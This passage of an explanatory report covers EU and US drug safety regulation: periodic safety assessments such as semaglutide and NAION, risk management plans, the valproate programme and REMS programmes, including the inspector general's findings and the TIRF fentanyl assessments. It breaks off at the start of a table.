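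PRAC reached its conclusion at its meeting of 2–5 June (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 2-5 June 2025*, 2025) and published the result on 6 June (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*). It recommended that the label list NAION as a very rare side effect. It also advised patients to contact a doctor without delay if they suddenly lost vision, and to stop semaglutide if the doctor confirmed NAION.

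The recommendation went to CHMP for an opinion and did not change the label by itself. EMA's announcement originally said that a binding Commission decision would follow, but the agency deleted that statement on 13 June. After a follow-up measure, the company normally changes the label through a separate procedure called a variation. EMA's announcement gives no date for the new label, so the documented part of the process runs from summer 2024 to June 2025, roughly a year.

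### How many assessments lead to changes

According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, PRAC began 911 periodic assessments that year and issued 906 recommendations. Of these, 604 covered only centrally authorised products, 257 covered substances with only national approvals, and 45 covered both centrally and nationally authorised products. The annual total has stayed between about 850 and 910 since 2021. EMA's *PRAC statistics* (2026) records 81 recommendations in July 2026.

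EMA's annual figures do not break down the 906 recommendations by outcome, so the share that led to changes is unclear. They also show that EMA updated the product information for 432 medicines in 2025 because of new safety data, but that total is not limited to updates resulting from periodic assessments.

The outcomes of PRAC's separate signal assessments are clearer. Of the 60 signals it assessed in 2025, 26 (43%) led to a label change, 12 led only to routine monitoring and 21 were still under review at the end of the year. Periodic reports probably lead to label changes less often, because companies must submit them even if nothing has happened. By contrast, EMA screened 1,201 potential signals that year and PRAC assessed only those that regulators had confirmed.

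### When the periodic procedure is too slow or too narrow

With yearly reports, a label change through the periodic procedure can take 271 days from the data lock point, not counting any wait for the assessment to start. The company has 70 days to submit the report, the committees have 134 days to assess it and the Commission has up to 67 days to decide. A case that arrived just after the previous data lock point could be almost 21 months old by the time of the decision, or nearly four years old with a three-year cycle.

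PRAC can open a signal assessment without waiting for a periodic report. If a periodic assessment leaves an important question unanswered, PRAC can require a follow-up measure, as it did for NAION. It can also bring the next report forward, though EMA says this should be rare. EMA generally advises against follow-up measures when companies report at least once a year, because the next report could arrive before the assessors have finished.

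The single assessment can also be too narrow, because it usually covers one substance. The FDA's NAION warning applied to every drug in semaglutide's class, while PRAC's conclusion covered only semaglutide. If PRAC suspects that a drug class causes a harm but the periodic reports contain too little evidence, EMA has to find another procedure that includes the other companies.

One option is a referral, in which EMA reviews a drug or a whole class on behalf of the EU. Regulators use referrals to resolve serious doubts about a drug's safety or benefit-risk balance, or disagreements between member states about its use. A referral usually ends in a binding Commission decision. PRAC can also recommend suspending or revoking an approval through a periodic assessment, but EMA suggests a referral may be better when the question needs a wider scientific review.

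Some harms are difficult to assess from individual cases. If a patient develops cancer or dementia ten years after starting a drug, there are usually many other possible causes. For these harms, EMA advises assessors to focus on studies that compare users with similar people who did not take the drug.

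## The EU risk management plan

In a risk management plan, a company commits to studying specific risks of a drug and adopting safeguards, and explains how it will check that the safeguards work. It reviews what it has learned about the drug separately, in periodic reports. According to EMA's *Risk management plans*, companies must submit a plan when they apply to sell a medicine in the EU, so the plan exists before the first periodic report. An older drug may have no plan, but regulators can require one when the company applies for a significant change to its approval. National authorities can also request one for a nationally approved drug if they are concerned that a risk affects its benefit-risk balance.

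According to EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2017), the plan's purpose is to document the risk management system "considered necessary to identify, characterise and minimise ..." of a drug. Most side effects are not important in this sense, so they appear on the label but not among the plan's safety concerns.

### The plan's seven parts

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
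| I | An overview of the drug |
| II | The safety specification: what the company knows and does not know about the drug's risks, ending in a list of safety concerns |
| III | The pharmacovigilance plan: how the company will study those concerns |
| IV | Any studies after approval of how well the drug works |
| V | The risk minimisation plan: the safeguards, and how the company will evaluate them |
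| VI | A summary |
| VII | Annexes, including study protocols, follow-up questionnaires and details of additional safeguards |

Parts II, III and V are the core of the plan. In the safety specification, the company presents the evidence it uses to choose its safety concerns. It begins with the disease and the people who have it, because they may be prone to certain harms whatever medicine they take. People with diabetes, for instance, often develop eye disease. The company then covers animal studies, the people in its trials, the groups those trials left out and any experience since approval.

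Semaglutide's list drew on several of these sources. For example, it included thyroid cancer because of the animal studies, and use in pregnancy because the trials left out pregnant women. Companies also have to consider illegal misuse in this part of the plan, as Novo Nordisk did.

### Which risks count as important

Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017), an identified risk is important if it is likely to affect the drug's benefit-risk balance. It should usually also require a safeguard or further study, such as finding out which patients are most at risk. A label warning counts as a safeguard if it advises a specific clinical action, such as monthly liver tests.

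A potential risk is important if, once confirmed, it would affect the drug's balance of benefits and risks, and it usually needs further study. Missing information belongs in the plan if the company expects the drug to be used in a way, or by a group of patients, that it knows too little about. There should also be a scientific reason to think the drug's safety might differ there. For example, a lack of trial data on patients with kidney failure may not be enough if the kidneys play almost no part in clearing the drug from the body.

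Suppose a cancer drug makes most patients feel sick for a day and gives a few of them Stevens-Johnson syndrome (SJS), the severe skin reaction from the signal example. The plan should include SJS because it can kill, and a doctor who stops the drug at the first blister may save the patient. The plan should leave out the nausea, because doctors already know how to treat it and another study would change nothing.

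NAION is harder to classify. It is probably too rare to outweigh semaglutide's benefits for most people with diabetes, but the harm can be permanent, and PRAC advises a specific clinical action, which is to stop the drug after a confirmed diagnosis. The case for listing it, as WHO's advisory committee wanted, seems stronger.

### Matching each concern to a study or a safeguard

The company has to decide what to do about each concern on the list. The table shows how it might do so for the invented cancer drug.

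| Safety concern | Study (Part III) | Safeguard (Part V) |
|---|---|---|
| SJS (important identified risk) | Compare patients who developed SJS with patients who did not, to find out who is most at risk | A label warning to stop the drug at the first blister, and a card for patients to carry |
| Irregular heartbeat, seen in animals (important potential risk) | Compare users with similar patients taking another drug | Label advice to record the heart's rhythm before treatment |
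| Use in severe liver disease (missing information) | Measure how quickly these patients clear the drug from the blood | A statement on the label that no data exist for this group |

The pharmacovigilance plan starts with routine work, mainly collecting and analysing reports of suspected reactions. A company can improve those reports with a standard questionnaire for a particular reaction. For SJS, it might ask every reporting doctor when the rash began, how much skin it covered and what else the patient was taking. If routine work can't answer a safety question, the company adds a study, and regulators can make that study a condition of the drug's approval.

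A later version of EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* includes a checklist covering whether these studies are necessary, feasible and able to answer the scientific question, and whether their deadlines are realistic. The studies must also be non-promotional. EU law prohibits safety studies that promote a drug, as when a company pays thousands of doctors to "study" a new drug by prescribing it.

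Part V must justify each safeguard separately and state what it should achieve. For SJS, a good aim would be for doctors to stop the drug within a day of the first symptoms, which the company could check in medical records. "Raise awareness of SJS" would be a poor aim, because a doctor can be aware of SJS and still miss the first blister.

### Routine and additional measures

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) separates the message of a risk minimisation measure from the tool that delivers it. For the cancer drug, the message is to stop treatment and call a doctor if the skin blisters. Both the label and the patient card deliver this message.

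Routine tools are those that apply to essentially every drug. They include the product information for doctors, the leaflet for patients, the text on the box, the pack size and the rules on who may prescribe the drug. Some don't rely on written information. For example, a small pack limits how much a patient can take in an overdose and brings the patient back to the doctor sooner. EMA expects routine tools to be enough for most risks.

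Regulators should require additional measures only if the drug's benefits might not outweigh its risks without them. Most are educational materials, such as a guide for doctors, a checklist, a diary for patients or a form that doctor and patient work through together. Companies and regulators have to weigh the seriousness of the risk against the burden on patients and clinics, and consider whether people will be able to carry out the measure.

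The strictest additional measures are control programmes, which restrict access to the drug. For example, a programme may allow only trained doctors to prescribe the drug, allow only accredited hospitals to use it, or require a pharmacist to see proof of a medical test before dispensing it. Some drugs also need a system that tracks each pack from the factory to the clinic. The nearest American equivalent is the "elements to assure safe use" in a REMS. EMA reserves control programmes for rare cases in which a serious risk could have a particularly severe impact and education would not be enough. Its examples are harm to an unborn child, advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and misuse or abuse that could seriously harm patients or the public.

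These measures are legally binding because they form part of the drug's approval. The company writes the materials, but each member state's authority must approve them and the distribution plan before the company sends anything out. The materials may not advertise the drug. EMA discourages even the company's logo, which may appear only once and only if there is a reason to include it.

### Valproate: preventing exposure in pregnancy

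Valproate is a long-established treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. It can cause birth defects and lasting developmental problems in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Regulators still allow it because some patients' seizures respond to nothing else, and uncontrolled seizures can be fatal.

Since 2018, the EU has allowed women who could become pregnant to take valproate only under a pregnancy prevention programme. A doctor must check that the woman is not pregnant before she starts, explain the risk and make sure she uses effective contraception throughout treatment. A specialist must review the treatment at least once a year, and the doctor and patient complete a form each time to confirm that they have discussed the risk. The programme combines routine tools, such as a warning on the box, with additional ones, including guides for doctors and patients and a patient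 card.

The programme depends on several people each doing their part. The neurologist has to receive the guide, read it and raise contraception with a patient who may have come to talk about her seizures. The patient may then need to see another doctor to get it. If any of them assumes that someone else has dealt with contraception, the patient may have every document in the programme and still become pregnant while taking valproate.

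EMA adapted the risk management cycle in its 2024 guidance from a paper on what patients and health professionals said during the EU's valproate review. It has also published separate guidance for drugs that can harm an unborn child, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum I*. Companies do not have to redesign existing programmes immediately to follow this guidance, but should take it into account when they amend one.

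### Did the measure work?

EMA's 2024 guidance divides the evaluation of a measure into three levels. Applied to valproate, they might look like this:

| Level | What a company could measure |
|---|---|
| Reach and knowledge | The share of neurologists who received the guide, and the share of patients who know about the risk |
| Behaviour | How many women start valproate, how many have a pregnancy test first and how many use effective contraception |
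| Health outcomes | Pregnancies per 1,000 women taking valproate each year, and the number of children harmed |

Reach is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence of safety, since a company can deliver a guide to every neurologist in Europe without preventing any pregnancies. Health outcomes matter most, but they may take years to appear and have many causes. Behaviour is often the most useful compromise, because prescription and medical records show what doctors did. Surveys are less reliable because they depend on doctors' own accounts, and the doctors who respond are probably more likely than average to have read the guide.

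Even good prescribing data need careful interpretation, because exposed pregnancies can fall when fewer women take a drug as well as when fewer users become pregnant. Suppose 10,000 women take a drug like valproate and 20 in every 1,000 become pregnant each year, which makes 200 exposed pregnancies. After a programme begins, the number of users falls to 6,000 and the pregnancy rate to 15 per 1,000, which makes 90. The fall in users alone would have cut the total to 120, so it accounts for 80 of the 110 exposed pregnancies avoided, and the lower rate accounts for the other 30.

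The programme may not account for all 110. Prescribing might already have been falling, or a medical society might have changed its treatment guidelines in the same year. EMA asks companies to consider such explanations, along with media coverage, disruptions such as a pandemic, and changes in what insurers pay for. A researcher would want several years of data from before the programme to estimate what would have happened without it.

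The evaluation may also have to cover what happened to the 4,000 women who no longer take the drug. Some may have switched to a safer treatment, but others may have moved to one that controls their seizures less well, or stopped treatment. Doctors might also become wary of prescribing the drug to patients the programme was not meant to cover, such as women past the menopause. If a company counted only exposed pregnancies, it would miss these effects and record a woman who stopped valproate and then died in a seizure as a success. EMA calls these unintended outcomes, and regulators can ask companies to study them.

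EMA expects an initial evaluation within about 12 to 24 months and an overall evaluation within four years. The company should set its criteria for success in advance. For example, it might decide that 80% of new patients should have a pregnancy test before their first prescription. If the records show 60%, the company has missed its target but doesn't yet know why. Interviews might reveal that neurologists expect the family doctor to arrange the test. Sending the neurologists another copy of the guide would not help then. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) covers how to combine such interviews with numerical data.

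If a drug has only routine safeguards, such as label warnings, the company generally doesn't have to study whether they work and can rely on its normal monitoring. If doctors ignore a warning, the company could therefore fail to notice until patients report harm.

Companies include these results in the periodic report. Since 12 February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) has also required the report to include updates on implementation. A company whose first evaluation is two years away has no results to report, but it can still tell regulators whether doctors have received the guide.

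The laws behind these duties may change. In 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's main pharmaceutical directive and regulation, but EMA's April 2026 guidance still applies the existing ones.

It is less clear whether evaluations lead companies and regulators to change their safeguards. Francisca and colleagues studied medicines the EU approved between 2006 and 2017. Those that began without additional measures were unlikely to gain any within five or ten years, and those that began with them were unlikely to lose them. When a medicine did gain additional measures, the usual trigger was new safety information from spontaneous reports or clinical trials. The researchers described the role of effectiveness evaluations as unclear.

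The findings could mean that regulators chose well at the start, or that nobody seriously reconsidered a safeguard once it was in place. The study predates the 2024 guidance, under which evaluations should be designed to show whether a measure needs changing or can end. EMA also expects companies to reconsider additional measures shortly before generics can enter the market. After that, several companies would have to maintain the same programme, and stopping or changing it would take more coordination.

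### How the list of concerns changes

Unlike periodic reports, plans usually have no fixed schedule. A company updates its plan when regulators ask, when new information could significantly change the benefit-risk balance, or when it reaches a milestone such as the end of a study. Applying to sell the drug for a new disease or in a new form can also require an update. In exceptional cases, regulators set a date for the next version in advance.

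A company can remove concerns from the list as well as add them. It may remove an important identified risk once it understands the risk well, has no outstanding studies of it and no longer needs additional measures. By then, any specific precautions should be part of ordinary medical practice. The company can remove a gap in knowledge when it has enough data to fill the gap, or when no further work could reasonably be expected to do so. A shorter list therefore does not always mean that the company knows more.

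*Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger et al., 2022) describes how Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, applied the 2017 criteria to its own plans. A working group wrote three decision procedures for removing or reclassifying concerns, and the teams responsible for each drug followed them. The number of concerns fell substantially for most products, and European regulators accepted all but a few of the proposed changes.

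The lists were shorter because the criteria for inclusion had changed, not because the drugs had become safer. Janssen also had an interest in shorter lists, which mean fewer studies and safeguards to pay for. The regulators' agreement is some reassurance that the company did not remove too much, but we can't tell from one company's experience how others applied the criteria or whether anyone later regretted a removal.

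In Japan, which has its own rules for these plans, lists of safety concerns have tended to grow. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (2025) covers 38 plans over the eight years after approval, during which the total number of concerns rose from 333 to 378. Companies added 52 concerns and removed seven, all of them items of missing information. They also upgraded 14 potential risks to identified risks. Plans for drugs that gained further approvals during the eight years added an average of 2.73 concerns, compared with 0.48 for the others.

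If a plan includes every suspected risk, assessors have to read about many settled questions to find the few that still need work. Doctors who receive a guide for every minor risk may stop reading the guides. But a company might stop monitoring a risk because a shorter plan no longer lists it.

The periodic report guards against this because it has a separate list of safety concerns with different criteria. The plan covers a risk if the company still has something to study or a safeguard to manage, whereas the report also follows risks that are under control. Periodic reports go to regulators around the world, so their lists may include concerns that only a regulator outside the EU has raised. EMA expects a report to include at least the concerns in the EU plan at the start of the reporting period, and to explain any differences. Companies must also discuss any new safety issue, even if it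 is on neither list.

Findings from periodic reports can also change the plan. EMA tells its assessors that if PRAC identifies a new important risk while assessing the reports, PRAC can ask every company that sells the substance to add the risk to its existing plan under the same name. The rest of the companies' lists don't have to match. For a centrally approved drug, the company can submit a revised plan with the report, and regulators can approve both in one procedure. Companies with national approvals update their plans afterwards.

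Suppose oncologists everywhere learn to stop the invented cancer drug at the first blister, and deaths from SJS become very rare. The company could then remove SJS from its plan and stop issuing the patient card, while continuing to track cases in its periodic reports. If deaths rose again, perhaps because doctors had begun to prescribe the drug for a skin disease whose symptoms hide the early signs of SJS, the next report should show the increase. PRAC could then recommend putting SJS back in the plan, with a new safeguard for doctors who treat that disease.

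## The US risk evaluation and mitigation strategy

Every new medicine in the EU needs a risk management plan, but the FDA relies on labelling for most drugs. It requires a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) only if it concludes that a drug needs further safeguards for its benefits to outweigh its risks. EU regulators use a similar test to decide whether a medicine needs additional risk minimisation measures.

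Congress created the REMS in 2007, when it added section 505-1 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had already approved a small number of drugs with similar programmes, according to *REMS* (2019), its guidance on when a REMS is necessary. The 2007 law authorised the agency to require a REMS and obliged companies to assess at set dates whether it was working.

### When the FDA can require a REMS

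Before approving a drug, the FDA must consider six factors, which the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lists:

- how many people are likely to take the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug should help them
- how long they will take it
- how serious its possible harms are, and how often those harms occur in similar people anyway
- whether its active ingredient is new

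No single factor determines what a REMS requires. If a drug can damage the liver but the liver recovers when the patient stops in time, a REMS could require regular blood tests. If the harm is permanent and nobody can predict who will suffer it, the REMS might instead require doctors to explain the risk before treatment and patients to sign a form confirming the discussion. The FDA also considers whether the likely prescribers already know how to manage the danger, since a cancer specialist may not need training on a reaction that would be new to a dermatologist.

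After approval, the FDA can require a REMS if it learns of new safety information, which may come from a trial, reports of harm, the scientific literature or a new analysis of old data. For example, it required one for the antidepressant Wellbutrin after reports of suicide-related events in people taking it to stop smoking. Once the FDA requires a REMS, the company has 120 days to propose one, unless the agency sets another reasonable deadline. If the FDA believes a drug's risks would exceed its benefits even with a REMS, it refuses approval or considers seeking the drug's withdrawal.

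### What a REMS can contain

The mildest requirements are to provide information. A company may have to write a medication guide, which pharmacists hand to patients with the drug, or carry out a communication plan, such as sending letters to doctors. For drugs that people may abuse or overdose on, the FDA can also require packs that hold a limited supply, or packaging for safe disposal.

The strictest requirements are the elements to assure safe use. The FDA can impose them only for an effective drug that it would otherwise reject or withdraw, and they must address a specific serious risk listed on the label. If the drug is already on sale without them, the FDA must first determine that milder requirements are not enough.

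The law lists six elements. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, illustrates four of them. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), by the health department's Office of Inspector General, describes the isotretinoin programme. Bosentan illustrates monitoring, and is taken from Boudes's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)* (2017). The remaining element is illustrated by "Drug X", which the FDA invented for its draft guidance, *REMS Assessment* (2019).

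| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers have special training, experience or certification | Doctors need certification to prescribe isotretinoin |
| Pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug have certification | Pharmacies need certification to dispense isotretinoin |
| Patients receive the drug only in certain settings | Clinics give Drug X only if they can treat a sudden reaction |
| Patients show evidence that they can use the drug safely | Patients who could become pregnant have a negative pregnancy test before receiving isotretinoin |
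| Patients undergo monitoring | Patients taking bosentan, for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, have monthly liver tests |
| Patients enrol in a registry | Isotretinoin's manufacturers maintain a pregnancy registry |

The company may also have to monitor whether pharmacies and clinics comply, for instance by auditing them or keeping a database of those that are certified.

These elements can keep a drug from people who need it. If only one hospital in a state is certified, a patient may have to drive for hours to reach it. Under the law, the elements may not unduly burden patients' access, and the FDA must pay particular attention to people who have serious diseases, live in rural areas or have functional limitations. The elements should also, as far as practicable, match those for similar drugs and fit pharmacies' existing systems. A company may not use them to block or delay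 approval of a generic competitor.

### Planning the assessment

A company must assess its REMS by 18 months and by three years after the FDA approves the programme, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can set more frequent dates, and often asks for assessments every six or twelve months when the risk is especially serious. It can end the scheduled assessments after three years if it determines that the company has adequately identified and assessed the drug's serious risks and is adequately managing them. The company must normally submit another assessment when it applies to sell the drug for a new use. The FDA can also require one at any time to evaluate whether the programme should change to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks or to reduce the burden on the health system. The statute sets no timetable for generic drugs, but the FDA can require their manufacturers to submit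 assessments.

The law requires each assessment to address whether the programme is meeting its goals, but does not describe how to find out. The FDA covers this in an assessment plan for each REMS. Its 2019 draft guidance advises companies to begin with the health outcome they want to achieve, then choose measurable objectives, metrics and data sources.

Drug X, for example, is a monthly infusion for a rare, progressive heart condition. In trials, up to 10% of patients had a serious neurological reaction within 30 minutes of a dose. A steroid injection can treat the reaction if someone notices it quickly. The strategy's goal is to prevent lasting neurological harm. Doctors must recognise the symptoms, clinics must watch patients for at least 30 minutes with the injection at hand, and a registry must record everyone who reacts, so that no one gives them the drug again.

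The FDA groups metrics into five categories. For Drug X, a company could use these:

| Category | Possible metric |
|---|---|
| Outreach | How many letters to doctors were opened |
| Implementation | How many prescriptions came from doctors without certification |
| Knowledge | What share of doctors can identify the symptoms |
| Safe use | What share of patients clinics watched for 30 minutes |
| Health outcomes | How many patients suffered lasting neurological harm |

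As in the EU, the company should set a threshold for success in advance, where feasible. Suppose it aims for clinics to watch 95% of patients, but they watch only 80%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 would go unwatched, and if reactions were as common as in the trials, up to 20 of them would have one with nobody there to treat it. The company can therefore recognise a serious failure before it has enough cases of lasting harm to compare.

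The FDA recommends several sources of data because each has weaknesses. If a REMS begins when the drug is approved, there is no earlier period to compare it with. If it begins later and requires doctors to report reactions, reports may rise even as reactions become rarer. A fall in prescriptions could mean that doctors have stopped giving the drug to people it would harm, or that suitable patients can't find a certified clinic.

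For programmes with elements to assure safe use, the company should also report on burden and access. It might count delayed prescriptions, complaints to its call centre, and regions with no certified clinic. EMA likewise asks companies to consider unintended outcomes, but in the United States the REMS law itself includes a duty to limit the burden.

### From a failed assessment to a changed programme

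Suppose Drug X's 18-month assessment shows that many clinics send patients home after ten minutes because they need the chairs. The company might propose that clinics record when each patient leaves and lose their certification if they repeatedly send patients home early.

The FDA's *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024) sets out its internal procedure for reviewing these reports. Staff check for missing information within 15 days of receiving a report and, if any is missing, write to the company by day 30. If the programme appears to be missing its goals, or staff can't tell, a wider team meets by day 150 to discuss whether to change the programme, the assessment plan or the label. The team also considers whether the drug still needs a REMS and whether to consult an advisory committee. The FDA aims to send its conclusions to the company by day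 180, but can extend the review.

The FDA can then order the company to propose a change within 120 days, or another reasonable period. It can ask the company to add, alter or remove a requirement. The agency normally has 180 days to act on the proposal, or 60 if the change is minor.

If each step takes its full normal time, 480 days pass between the report and the FDA's decision on the change. For an assessment submitted at 18 months, the decision would come about 34 months after the REMS began, only two months before the three-year assessment is due. That assessment would contain little evidence of whether the change had worked. However, the FDA can order a change at any time and set a shorter deadline to protect patients.

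A company that violates REMS requirements faces civil penalties. The statutory maximum, before any adjustment for inflation, is $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. If a violation continues after written notice, the penalty is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. A company would reach the $10 million limit in the twelfth period, after nearly a year of continued violation.

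For a drug with billions of dollars in sales, the fine might matter less than losing the right to sell it. The FDA can deem a drug misbranded if the company does not comply with the REMS, and the company may not ship a misbranded drug across state lines.

### What the inspector general found

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined this system's first years. It counted the REMS that the FDA approved between March 2008 and December 2011, interviewed FDA officials, and compared companies' assessments with the FDA's plans and deadlines. By the end of 2011, 57 programmes had required at least one assessment. The inspectors examined the latest assessment for each of the 49 programmes that had a written review from the FDA. They relied on the FDA's reviews to determine whether the programmes had met their goals.

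The FDA had approved 199 programmes, of which 119 required only a medication guide, 48 had a communication plan as their strictest requirement, and 32 included elements to assure safe use. Only 99 were still in force in 2012. Most of the others had ended because the FDA decided it could require a medication guide without a REMS. The FDA now lists current programmes on its website.

Companies left out information that the FDA had requested in 23 of the 49 assessments. One company, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost permission to dispense its drug because they broke the rules. Ten assessments were 3 to 70 days late, with a median delay of 17 days. Most of the delays were short, so the missing information seems the more serious problem.

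Few programmes had met all their goals, according to the FDA's reviewers. The table groups the programmes by their strictest requirement:

| FDA's conclusion | Elements to assure safe use | Communication plan | Medication guide | All programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Did not meet all goals | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Could not tell | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| No conclusion recorded | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
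| Total | 19 | 19 | 11 | 49 |

Programmes that missed their goals usually did so because patients or prescribers knew too little about the risks. A patient can fail a survey question about liver damage and still have every liver test on time, so these figures do not show that 42 programmes failed to protect patients. But for most of the drugs that needed the strictest safeguards, the FDA had either found a shortcoming or been unable to reach a conclusion.

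The agency was also slow to correct problems. It discussed changes to the programme with the companies in 16 of the 21 cases where goals were unmet, though it may have suggested smaller improvements in some of the other five. For 11 programmes, the inspectors could compare the latest assessment with an earlier one in which reviewers had found problems. Of the 22 problems found earlier, 19 remained in the latest assessments.

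The difficulty was partly legal, because the FDA could penalise a company for missing a deadline or omitting something the statute required, but not for leaving out information that only the assessment plan requested. Yet the FDA had taken no enforcement action even over late assessments, and its reviewers recommended telling only six of the 23 companies that their assessments were incomplete.

The FDA missed its own deadlines too. It aimed to finish reviews within 60 days when it was not discussing changes with the company, but took longer in 28 of 29 cases, though the median was only 69 days. The law also required it to evaluate the elements to assure safe use of at least one drug every year. By the end of 2011 it had completed one such evaluation, for isotretinoin, and it lacked data on how doctors had used the drug before the restrictions.

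### The search for evidence of benefit

Four years later, Boudes looked for public evidence that REMS were making drugs safer. He reviewed 42 programmes with elements to assure safe use that the FDA had issued or modified between December 2011 and late summer 2015. He searched the FDA's website, companies' sites and the medical literature, and found only five relevant studies and no FDA data showing that the programmes had improved safety.

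The results of those studies were mixed:

- **Varenicline:** people taking this stop-smoking drug generally understood its medication guide, but only 18% of those surveyed responded.
- **Bosentan:** patients did not have their monthly liver tests as consistently as the programme required.
- **Retigabine:** doctors and pharmacists knew too little about the risk that this epilepsy drug could prevent patients from emptying their bladders.
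- **Lenalidomide:** researchers received no reports of pregnancies exposed to this cancer drug and concluded that its safety programme, which predated the REMS, was preventing them.
- **Long-acting opioids:** after a course for prescribers, correct answers rose from 60% to 84%, but two months later a smaller group scored 69%.

The lenalidomide result is the most encouraging because it concerns the harm itself, although a count of reports would miss unreported pregnancies. The opioid study is a warning against testing doctors on the day they finish a course. Drug manufacturers, which had an interest in the results, conducted, collaborated on or funded every study except the one on varenicline.

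Boudes also criticised the programmes as inconsistent. Topiramate needed a REMS when combined with another drug for weight loss, because it can cause cleft lip and palate in babies, but not when doctors prescribed it alone for epilepsy or migraine. That difference may be reasonable, because the FDA must consider how serious the disease is and how much the drug helps, and a person with epilepsy may have much more to lose by going without treatment. For 11 drugs, however, the risks in the REMS differed from those in the most prominent warning on the label, and Boudes could find no reason for the discrepancies.

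The FDA had ended only three of the 42 programmes. Since Boudes used public sources, he could have missed unpublished evidence that some were working. But the patients and doctors who bore the burden of these programmes could not see that evidence either. He recommended that the FDA evaluate the programmes and publish the results.

### What has changed since 2013

The inspector general made seven recommendations, and the FDA agreed with six. The remaining one was that the FDA seek the power to enforce assessment plans. The agency said only that this deserved consideration if Congress revisited the law. The later changes address most of the recommendations, but not always in the way the inspectors wanted.

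| Recommendation | FDA's reply | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Find reliable ways to measure whether REMS work, and depend less on surveys | Agreed, and cited an initiative it had begun in 2011 | Draft guidance recommends combining several sources of data |
| Act when a programme misses its goals | Agreed, and planned guidance on writing goals | Staff must meet to discuss such cases |
| Evaluate the safe-use elements of one drug every year | Agreed, but said it had lacked data and experience | The law no longer requires a yearly evaluation |
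| Obtain information missing from assessments | Agreed, if it still needed the information | Staff write to the company within 30 days |
| Make assessment plans clearer, for example on survey sizes | Agreed, and planned workshops and guidance | Companies should set thresholds in advance, and the FDA reviews their methods |
| Seek power to enforce assessment plans | Neither agreed nor disagreed | The FDA says it can require a new plan if an assessment is inadequate |
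| Review assessments on time | Agreed, and was examining its process | The target is now 180 days |

Companies can now find out before they start a survey whether the FDA considers its methods adequate, including the number of patients to be questioned. According to FDA's *Review of Proposed Methodological Approaches* (2024), the agency aims to comment on proposed methods within 90 days. In FDA's *REMS Logic Model Framework to Link Program Design With Assessment* (2025), the agency also recommends that companies plan the assessment while they design the programme. A 2012 amendment had already required all REMS assessments to assess every goal. Previously, this requirement covered only the elements to assure safe use.

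Two of the changes relaxed the FDA's own obligations. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2011) required it to evaluate the safe-use elements of one or more drugs "at least annually", but the current law requires this only "periodically". The target for reviewing an assessment also rose from 60 days, which the agency often exceeded, to 180. A longer review may be more thorough, but patients could spend the extra months in a programme that does not work.

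Enforcement also remains uncertain. The FDA now describes the information in its assessment plans as required, and staff set a new deadline if a company leaves some out. If the company misses that deadline, staff meet to "determine next steps", which the 2024 procedure does not specify. The procedure also does not include a step for publishing the FDA's conclusions. The agency sends them to the company, and the public may learn of them only if staff take the matter to an advisory committee.

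## Two REMS programmes: fast-acting fentanyl and clozapine

Two programmes show how the FDA has acted on REMS assessments. The agency took years to tighten the rules for fast-acting fentanyl after companies' reports showed that many patients were getting a drug that could kill them. It also took years to remove rules that obstructed treatment with the antipsychotic clozapine.

### Fentanyl for cancer pain

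Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) products are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver the opioid fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. They start to work in 5 to 30 minutes, according to *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) REMS* (2018), a presentation by the TIRF REMS Industry Group, the companies that sold them. The FDA approved them only for cancer patients with breakthrough pain, which comes on suddenly despite regular painkillers.

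These patients must also be opioid-tolerant, meaning they have taken another opioid for at least a week at a daily dose equivalent to at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine. In people who are not opioid-tolerant, any dose of a TIRF product can slow breathing enough to cause death.

The FDA approved a single REMS for all these products in December 2011, and the companies launched it the following March. Doctors had to complete training and pass a test before prescribing to outpatients, and then sign an agreement with each patient. Pharmacies needed certification, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. Before dispensing, a pharmacist had to get authorisation from a central database. But the database recorded only TIRF prescriptions, so it could not show whether a patient was taking another opioid.

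### What five years of reports showed

The public learned how the programme was performing mainly because researchers asked for the records. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a Freedom of Information request to obtain the companies' reports and the FDA's replies for *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019). The FDA released 3,812 pages in January 2018, and another 1,065 after the researchers appealed against its redactions.

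The companies' surveys were mostly reassuring. After a year, 87% of prescribers and 86% of pharmacists knew that TIRF products were dangerous for patients without opioid tolerance. But the companies closed each survey after about 300 answers, and over the five years only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted responded. The first to reply may have been better informed than the rest. Even among prescribers who replied in the fourth year, 34% said they prescribed TIRF products for chronic pain unrelated to cancer.

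Prescription records were much less reassuring. At the FDA's request, the companies checked whether patients had recently filled a prescription for enough of another opioid to be tolerant. Of 25,322 patients, 12,916 (51%) had not. A later analysis put the share between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

The FDA responded to each report mostly by asking for more information:

| Report submitted | Finding on opioid tolerance | FDA's response |
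|---|---|---|
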